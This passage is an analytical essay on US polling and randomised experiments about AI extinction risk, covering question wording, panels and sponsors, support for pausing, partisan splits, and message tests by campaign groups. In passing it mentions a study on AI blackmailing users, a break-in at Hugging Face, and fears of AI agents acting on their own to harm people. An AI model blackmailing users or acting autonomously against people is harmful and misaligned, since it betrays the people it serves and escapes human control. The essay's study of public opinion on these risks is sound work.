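| YouGov for Yahoo | 1,770 adults, 23–27 October 2025 | How likely is it that "AI will destroy humanity"? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? (paraphrase) | 27% likely |
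| Public First for Politico | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? (paraphrase) | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | Adults, results published 30 September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? (paraphrase) | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The share of pessimistic answers halved between October and June and then almost tripled by September, probably because the pollsters were measuring different things rather than because opinion changed that much. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of ending humanity can reasonably call that unlikely and still be very concerned about it. Quinnipiac's question was especially easy to agree with, since its release describes a concern that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. The Yahoo question set no deadline, and the published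 answers add up to 100% without a "not sure" category. In the same survey, 13% were not sure whether AI's effect on humanity would be good or bad, so people with no opinion on whether AI would destroy humanity presumably had to choose an answer anyway.

Headline writers then made the answers sound stronger, much as they had with the blackmail study. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) counted everyone who saw at least a moderate risk as afraid, and Landymore's headline called the majority terrified. About two-fifths of that 63% had chosen "moderate", which is also a natural answer for someone who doesn't know. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) also counted people as afraid if they were only somewhat concerned, as 35% were in Quinnipiac's poll.

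### Questions that invite a yes

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster offers, particularly on an unfamiliar subject. Researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence, and the Yahoo survey seems to contain a good deal of it. 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% must have called both likely.

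A person could hold both views by thinking, for instance, that a fairly stupid machine can still escape human control. But many respondents probably used "somewhat likely" to mean "possible". In the same list, 60% thought AI would help solve problems such as cancer and climate change. The 53% who expected AI to destroy humanity may therefore include people who would agree just as readily with an optimistic prediction.

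Pollsters can reduce this bias by making people choose between opposing statements, as Fox News did in December 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The question included the accelerationists' favourite argument, but it was still not quite neutral, because few people like to reject an approach described as "careful".

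The wording of a question can also give people reasons to answer yes. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the American campaign group Demand Progress, reports a survey that asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, and gave weapons of mass destruction and the blackmail of users as examples. Of the respondents, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The question gave no reasons to doubt the danger, and it is easy to agree that something "could" happen, so it is surprising that more than a third did not say yes.

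### Panels and sponsors

Many of these results come from opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys. YouGov (2026) says it selects respondents from such a panel to represent the population. Pollsters then weight the answers. If a sample has too few young men, for example, each young man's answers count for more. Weighting can correct for age or education, but not for a difference that nobody measured. If people who join online panels use chatbots more than other people do, their opinions of AI may differ too.

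The alternative is a probability panel, for which researchers choose people at random and invite them to join. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used one to put the same core questions to about 1,300 adults in February–March and again in June–July. This method is slower and costs more, but it removes the worry that everyone in the sample volunteered. Many of the people invited still refuse, and the method doesn't protect against a badly worded question. The margin of error in a news report, such as Politico's 2.2 percentage points, covers only chance variation in who ends up in the sample, not errors caused by an unrepresentative panel or a leading question.

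Several polls come from groups that want regulation. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition, found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), 55% of voters in closely fought Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks, and 19% were more excited about its potential for growth. The announcement of the results also quotes a lobbyist calling for legislation "now". *Trump and AI* (2026), a results sheet that names no sponsor, reports that 76% of 1,007 likely voters prioritized safety in AI and 12% prioritized innovation, though "safety" could mean anything from preventing extinction to protecting children from chatbots.

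A sponsor's interest in a poll is a reason to read the question closely, but it doesn't make the result wrong. Demand Progress found that 76% of adults wanted AI companies to prove that their systems were safe before release. Quinnipiac, which does not campaign on AI, asked about a related proposal and found that 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Selective reporting is the more serious problem with sponsored polls, since a campaign group can ask ten fair questions and publicise only the three most helpful answers. The same caution applies to polls paid for by AI companies or their allies.

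### Slowing down or stopping

Support for regulation is high in almost every poll, but support for a pause depends on the alternatives.

| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Pause, because AI is "good enough", or continue, because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
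| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Four options on the pace of development | 30% stop until it is possible to evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

The remaining 23% in Quinnipiac's poll chose one of the other two options or gave no answer. Fewer than a third wanted to stop AI when they could choose to slow it down instead. The Future of Life Institute's respondents could support both a pause and slow, regulated development, and at least a third must have supported both, because the two shares add up to well over 100%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concludes that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, although most of its respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

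A campaigner can fairly claim that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but polls show a majority for a halt only when the question is worded in certain ways. Amodei's position of slowing down without stopping, which looked hard to explain in September, is apparently close to the most popular one.

Polls show that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In October 2026, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of adults thought so, while 27% thought the speed about right and 8% too slow, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports. In May, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) had reported a figure of 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll. The lower figure in October is not evidence that concern fell, because the two pollsters used different samples and questions. Only a repeat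 by the same pollster could show a change.

### Agreeing, ranking and voting

Respondents can easily agree that a danger exists, so pollsters learn more about how much it matters to them by asking them to compare it with something else. When Quinnipiac asked which of two dangers concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Carlsmith's argument is about autonomous systems, while Lazar and colleagues were more worried about human misuse.

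Asking people to rate problems one at a time is less useful for comparing their priorities, because they can call everything important. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. These results are a problem for politicians who respond to warnings about AI by citing competition with China, but they don't show what people would give up to keep AI under control.

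The Argument's poll came closest to measuring both whether voters believe in the risk and how much it matters to them. It found that 27% of voters thought humanity would probably go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and still left AI out of their top two.

These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. The other 4% who ranked it highly must have had different reasons, perhaps their jobs or a nearby data centre. About 7% of voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else, which is hardly any difference given the rounding. Believing that AI would end humanity apparently made people hardly any more likely to treat it as a political priority.

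The claim in the headline of Jain's article that these voters "don't care" is a little unfair. Respondents could name only two issues, and a family that can't pay its rent would probably name that as one of them. Some people may have thought extinction was centuries away, or that no politician could prevent it. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade did not show how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans, and opinion moved only afterward. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI salient.

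In January 2026, the American polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people. AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, although it had risen more in importance over the past year than any other issue. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported from the firm's polling that AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. Both descriptions can be accurate, since ten issues ranked below AI, but they leave very different impressions.

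In July, Pew Research Center asked voters to name, in their own words, the one subject they most wanted candidates to discuss, and economic issues led (*Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms*, 2026). Coxon's resignation did not change that order. On 29 October, Saad (2026) reported for Gallup in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. An AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), published the day before the election.

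In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), published on 29 September, 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. A voter with that preference can still choose a candidate based on another issue, such as health care. Opinions on the politics of AI may also not have been firmly settled. When Quinnipiac asked which party would handle each of seven issues better, 16% had no opinion about AI, compared with between 4% and 6% for the other six issues, which ranged from immigration to corruption.

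### Before and after the resignation

The clearest test of whether the September warnings changed opinion would compare answers to the same question from shortly before and shortly after 8 September, but pollsters rarely happen to have asked a suitable question just before an event. Although several had repeated questions about AI in earlier years, only one of the comparisons below includes a poll from after the resignation.

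| Question, repeated by the same pollster | Earlier answer | Later answer | Spans 8 September? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | Yes |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in education | 54%, April 2025 | 64%, March 2026 | No |
| Quinnipiac: the government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 | No |
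| Gallup: trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31%, 2025 | 27%, 2026 | No |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46%, 2023 | 36%, late 2024 | No |

The March figure in the first row comes from Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and the next two rows come from Quinnipiac University's trend tables (2026). The fourth row is from Gallup (2026), and MarketingProfs reported the 2024 figure in the last row.

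On Quinnipiac's first question, the share of people who expected more harm than good rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Over the next six months it fell by two points, which Quinnipiac described as little changed, despite the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay. So the events of the summer and autumn did not make Americans noticeably gloomier about AI in their daily lives.

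People's use of AI is weaker evidence about fear of extinction, because someone who becomes convinced that AI might kill everyone in ten years may still find it useful for writing emails. Quinnipiac's 73% is also not comparable to the 80% who were concerned about AI in its March poll of 1,397 adults (Texas Scorecard, 2026), because the March question was about AI in general and the September one was about human survival.

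YouGov's question about the end of the human race would be a better test, but in the available national figures from before the resignation, concern changed without any obvious cause. It fell by ten points between 2023 and late 2024, and YouGov then found it rising again during 2025. A rise of a few points in the autumn of 2026 would therefore be hard to attribute to one resignation.

The best evidence of a sudden change in salience is the one-week jump in the poll that Tyler Johnston cited in September. Blue Rose's January results had already shown that an issue can rise quickly in salience without ranking high. A third round of Annenberg's questions would be valuable because the first two took place before the resignation and the centre does not depend on volunteers.

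### Democrats, Republicans and the people in charge

Liberals and conservatives used to be about equally worried about human extinction from AI. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

The parties had begun to differ before President Trump's posts about a hoax. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said they were concerned that "a technology", not specifically AI, would end the human race. Trump already opposed restrictions on AI by then, so he may still have influenced both sides. Liberals may also have become more hostile to AI companies for other reasons, such as the companies' wealth or closeness to the White House.

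Partisan differences are larger on policy than on the risk itself. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters, and equal shares of the two groups thought it almost certain. A pause had the support of 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters, but even among Trump voters, fewer (40%) wanted to continue. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. A Republican politician who opposes any slowdown therefore disagrees with many of the party's voters.

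Age differences are less consistent. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, whereas a Fox News poll found that voters 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too fast. The polls covered different populations and asked different questions, and young people's views may also have changed. Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI fell especially sharply among adults under 30 between 2025 and 2026.

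Neither party has clearly won the public's confidence on AI. On 15 September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac found Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%, and in October AP-NORC found that few people thought either party had an advantage. Such differences are common when many people have no firm view on an issue. There was more agreement about the government's performance. AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought neither the Trump administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

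Many people distrust the leaders of AI companies, but many also think their warnings are sincere. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in these leaders, including 45% who had none at all. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. These findings are compatible because people can believe that an executive is sincerely frightened without trusting that executive to decide what happens next.

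## Randomised experiments on messages about AI risk

Campaigners can't work out from polls which message to use. Suppose 60% of people who have watched a video about AI risk are worried about AI, compared with 40% of everyone else. The video may have worried them, or worried people may have gone looking for it. Random assignment avoids this problem. If a computer picks 1,000 people out of 2,000 at random to see the video, the two groups will have roughly the same mix of ages, politics and existing fears, so a large difference in their later answers must come from the video. With groups of this size, a gap of less than about four percentage points could just be luck.

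Several studies that campaigners cite don't meet this standard. Some have no control group, and others only record which message people say they find most compelling.

### Early tests without a control group

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to inform the public about threats to humanity, tested news articles and videos about AI in December 2022. It recruited 500 American and Dutch adults, 50 for each of ten surveys, and asked them before and after seeing the material how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In April 2023 the Observatory ran a second round with 350 Americans and seven media items, and the average estimate rose for all seven.

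These rises are hard to interpret because every participant saw a warning. Participants answered the same question twice within minutes, with an alarming article in between, so they could guess which way the researchers expected their answers to move. A control group that read about something else would have shown how much of the rise came from repeating the question. The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also had no control group.

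One of the Observatory's more useful results comes from answers participants gave before seeing any articles. When asked for three possible causes of human extinction, about 7% of participants in the first round named AI. About 12% did so four months later, by which time at least 80% had heard of ChatGPT. The comparison is imperfect because the second round left out Dutch participants.

### Fear, hope and a single victim

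Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, ran a randomised experiment with 1,200 Americans, split into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about AI risk. All three articles explained that AI might cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because it escapes their control. The fear article dealt only with the dangers, the hope article emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

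| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk, from 1 to 7 | The fear article raised it most, then the mixed one, then the hope one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three articles raised it, with no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause | The fear article had the strongest effect |
| Intention to read or talk about the risk | The fear and hope articles raised it slightly |

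Nine percent of people who read the fear article called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group.

In the experiment described in Johanna's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, average support for AI regulation was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three groups were small enough to be due to chance. They don't establish the claim, in an automatic summary beneath the post, that a more hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation".

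Johanna also asked readers how they felt, how credible they found the article and how well they thought regulation would work. People who felt more fear or expected regulation to work tended to support it more. Readers found the hope article more credible than the fear article, and it made them expect regulation to work better, which may explain why it did at least as well. However, only the choice of article was randomised, so readers' reactions may not have caused their support. Someone who trusts the government, for example, may both expect regulation to work and support it, whatever the article contains.

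The experiment also used only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of an article could have produced its effect, as a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out. Johanna also advised caution, having tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The experiment is decent evidence that a frightening article makes people see more risk, but it gives campaigners for regulation little reason to prefer hope to fear.

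*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes Tabi Ward's honours thesis, which compared stories about one person with statistics about many. In the study, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short text about a danger such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Stories with a single victim raised concern more than the statistical versions did, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The difference was tiny, at 0.06 points on the study's measure of concern (standard error 0.03).

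Extinction is an awkward subject for stories about individual victims because its billions of potential victims are all hypothetical. But the most compelling story in Ward's study was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one set in an imagined future rather than based on a real news report. This suggests that writers can make a future danger vivid by describing a person it harms.

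A vivid story can also leave out the politics. In experiments that were not about AI risk, *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a tool that helps people co-write a story with an AI system about how a distant policy risk would affect their own lives. The stories made the consequences concrete but sometimes left "institutions and policy causes abstract". Similarly, someone moved by the fate of one nerve-agent victim may still not know which law to ask for.

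### Jobs, children and extinction

Campaigners who want to stop leading with extinction often cite a study by the Seismic Foundation, the group of marketing veterans working on AI safety. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and that messages about existential risk had the least. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

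Each respondent answered 15 questions instead of being randomly assigned one message. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and respondents chose the most and least compelling of the four. A typical respondent therefore saw each message about three times. Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It prevents people from rating every message as compelling, and the random selection keeps any message from always appearing beside weak ones. The researchers had no control group and did not measure whether respondents did anything afterwards.

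The result is therefore a fair ranking of people's opinions about the messages. It doesn't show how the messages affect people, who may be poor judges of what would move them to sign a petition or contact a politician. The scores are also relative, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages would have led people to contact their representatives.

Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, scored very badly and lowered the average for the whole theme. Without it, the theme's average was zero, because people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. One badly written sentence about extinction could have lowered that theme's score in the same way.

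The abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the paper reports that the theme came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people's tendencies to avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. Their focus groups also complicate the case for talking about jobs, because participants cared a great deal about their work but often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

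The researchers have an interest in the subject. Two work for Seismic and the others for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their paper is openly about how to mobilise the public. Seismic has also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. The researchers take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes from a June 2025 survey, so the October result suited a strategy it was developing.

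Better evidence comes from a randomised trial run in Britain in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, which studies social movements. The lab registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, reports the results. The 3,467 participants read about harms from AI, and the lab measured how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

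These scores would mean that reading about extinction was a seventh as effective as reading about the environment only if zero on the index meant no willingness to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But the essay gives only the overall figure, so it doesn't show whether reading about the environment produced more signatures than reading about extinction. It also reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but, as in Johanna's study, participants weren't randomly assigned to feel angry.

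The essay retells some of its sources loosely. For example, it describes one of the psychological barriers in the Seismic paper as the lack of a hero or victim, when the paper was about personal relevance. In its funding request, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab aimed to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners "can use immediately". It also set a target of finding at least three to five concerns and framings that increase mobilisation, which gave it a reason to hope for clear differences.

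Even so, two groups using different methods in different countries both found that messages about extinction ranked at the bottom. Their results differ on which messages work best. Jobs did best in the American study but scored well below the environment in Britain, and Seismic had not tested messages about the environment. Campaigners therefore have fairly good reason to think that extinction is a weak way to recruit strangers, but much less reason to be confident about what to use instead. Low-ranked messages can still have an effect. In Johanna's experiment, all three articles about catastrophe raised support for regulation compared with the control group.

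Inaccurate messages can also work well. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combined experiments on more than 1,000 videos and found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than other topics did. The firm's sample script includes the claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. The technology think tank ITIF objects in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that this figure has no credible basis. The objection is reasonable, since Blue Rose gives no source for the figure. The experiments measured whether videos helped a party, so they don't show whether the videos were true or whether they made anyone more worried about losing control of AI.

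Messages that favour AI can change opinions too. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested messages about AI's environmental effects on 2,142 Americans. Positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. In real life, people who hear a warning about AI will often hear a reply too, but most experiments on warnings don't include one.

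### Testing the messenger

For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies showed American voters statements by Pope Leo XIV, Senator Josh Hawley, Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen and David Sacks with the names removed. Voters agreed most with the pope and next most with Hawley. Because they didn't know who was speaking, this shows the appeal of the pope's words, not of his authority. A proper test of the messenger would show everyone the same words and randomly vary the name attached to them. The institute has endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

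The Existential Risk Observatory's 2023 round provides some evidence about trust in news outlets. The table's third column shows how many people, after seeing the item, ranked AI higher as a possible cause of extinction or named it for the first time.

| Item | Trusted the outlet | Ranked AI higher or newly named it | Rise in average extinction estimate | Rise in concern, 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
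| The Economist | over 80% | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN | over 80% | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | over 80% | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time (Yudkowsky) | over 80% | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time (Barten and Yampolskiy) | over 80% | – | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | 62% | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | 55% | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

The Observatory concluded that reputable outlets were more effective. But each outlet supplied a different item, so the content could explain the differences just as well. One Time article raised the average estimate by 11 points and the other by only about 4, although both came from the same trusted outlet. The groups were also small, and the gap between The Economist and Fox News in the third column is about 26 people against 15.

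Focus groups in the summer of 2026 gave a hint of how people respond to company leaders as messengers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial up or down to show their reaction to a script as they heard it. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

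For the August round, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Engagious reports that the account had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that many people were horrified. The comparison is suggestive, but Engagious did not randomly assign participants to the scripts, and it had changed other parts too. For example, the August version openly acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber.

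Participants in the July groups supported six proposed measures, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If this is true of voters in general, supporters of such rules may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction. But none of the six was a pause or a prohibition, which would be much harder to justify without the risk of extinction.

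### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics care more about what warnings of extinction distract from than about whether they persuade people. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that nearly all critics of the 2023 open letters thought the letters neglected current problems. Gary Marcus made the same criticism in September 2026.

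The charge is most convincing when it concerns institutions. A newspaper has one front page, a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. Once extinction is on the agenda, it can take priority over almost any other issue, because a small chance of everyone dying seems to outweigh a wrongful arrest or a biased loan decision. The people who suffer such harms usually have less influence than the scientists and executives who warn about superintelligence. The executives may also benefit, since discussing a future system is more comfortable than answering for what a current product did. Testing next year's models for dangerous abilities also doesn't help someone whom a facial recognition system has misidentified.

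The title of *Big bang, low bar* hints at one reply: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. This is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't show that doing so has no downsides.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about existential risks makes people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

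Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. The last column gives the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, adjusted for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this probability is below 0.05. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without it, 69 tests of effects that don't exist would produce three or four false positives on average.

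| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Ability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Ability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Ability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Ability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
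| Ability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of the seven effects on immediate harms was negative, the direction that would suggest the headlines had distracted people. In the May experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect did not appear again in the larger June experiment. Overall, the experiments are evidence against the headlines strongly distracting individuals, though the results are more mixed than the article's title suggests. Participants in every group also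 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

Participants rated each harm separately, as in many polls, which makes distraction harder to detect. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings, but their main analysis uses the separate ratings. A stricter test would have people choose between the two kinds of risk, for instance by dividing a sum of public money between them.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into two claims: that such talk makes politics focus on the future, and that this focus takes something away from addressing present harms. It cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that policymakers and the public were not ignoring current harms even as interest in existential risk grew. It concludes that the charge is "largely unsupported".

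American news coverage of AI in 2022–24 seems to have given little space to extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the one-sentence statement on AI risk came out in May 2023, but stayed very low. News reports linking suicides to chatbots prompted far more searches. Searches for "AI regulation" had been near zero until August 2025, when one of these cases, the death of a 16-year-old in California, was in the news.

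However, attention to both subjects could have grown even if one held the other back, because ChatGPT made almost everything about AI more newsworthy. Present harms may have received more attention than before, but less than they would have without the talk of extinction.

Evidence about individual worry can't settle the question for institutions either. People can become more worried about both kinds of harm, as some of Hoes and Gilardi's participants did, but a committee that has time for ten hearings and gives four to superintelligence has only six left for other topics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. Researchers could study them by tracking hearings, front pages and grants before and after a burst of attention to extinction, such as the one that followed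 Jacob Coxon's resignation. If committees postponed planned work on deepfakes or children's chatbots to discuss superintelligence, the critics would have much stronger evidence.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a scandal over a present harm could lead to independent audits, testing before release and clearer legal liability, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that lawmakers might instead stop at parental controls, which could distract from existential risk by calming the public without making anyone better able to govern powerful AI.

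### The limits of a single sitting

Almost all of these studies measured people's reactions in the same sitting as the message. Campaigns need effects that last until someone votes or writes to a politician. They also usually repeat their messages, which may strengthen the effect or make people tired of them. The Existential Risk Observatory cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but it did not check whether the effects it measured lasted.

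Most of the outcomes are also statements rather than actions. Agreeing in a survey that the government should regulate AI commits a respondent to nothing. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes a better way to measure persuasion, although its chatbots argued for political causes in general. After a conversation, participants could sign a real British petition with their own name and email address. They could also direct money either to the organisation behind the petition or to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. A similar experiment on AI could offer a choice between a group working on extinction risk and one working on present harms. Because the same money could not go to both, this would test the charge that warnings about extinction distract from present harms.

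Hoes and Gilardi, Ward, and the Existential Risk Observatory all recruited paid volunteers through Prolific, a website that supplies survey participants. A commenter on the Observatory's first study warned that Prolific's American members are unusually liberal and well educated. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison among participants, but the results may not hold for other people. This is a concern when conservatives and liberals respond differently to the same warning, as they did in Engagious's July groups.

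All the experiments with known dates took place before September 2026. If researchers repeated them now, many people in the control group would already have come across Coxon's warning, so one more article might have little effect. It might also have more effect than before, because there is now a real break-in to illustrate the danger. And since President Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, an article that changed Republicans' and Democrats' views by similar amounts in 2024 might now widen the gap between them.

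## What campaigns report: videos, events and meetings with lawmakers

Campaign groups can count behaviour that experiments on paid volunteers rarely capture. People watch a video, attend an evening lecture or email an MP, and some MPs sign a public statement.

Without a control group, though, nobody can tell how many of those MPs would have spoken up anyway. The group that ran the campaign also usually decides what counts as a meeting or a supporter, and often publishes the totals in fundraising appeals.

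### Borrowed audiences

AI safety groups avoided the general public for years, partly because they feared that attention would start a race to build superintelligence, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

The Frame Fellowship is one of the newer attempts to reach a wider audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the fellowship supported about a dozen experienced video makers for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time dealt with AI's impact on society. Videos about workplace automation counted, so a fellow could meet this condition without mentioning extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts on TikTok as JatGPT and mostly covers work and jobs. About 70% of her followers are women, and she has viewers in East Africa and the African diaspora who might never otherwise hear from the AI-safety community in Berkeley. The Future of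 Life Institute runs a similar programme, which had funded 30 projects by the spring of 2026.

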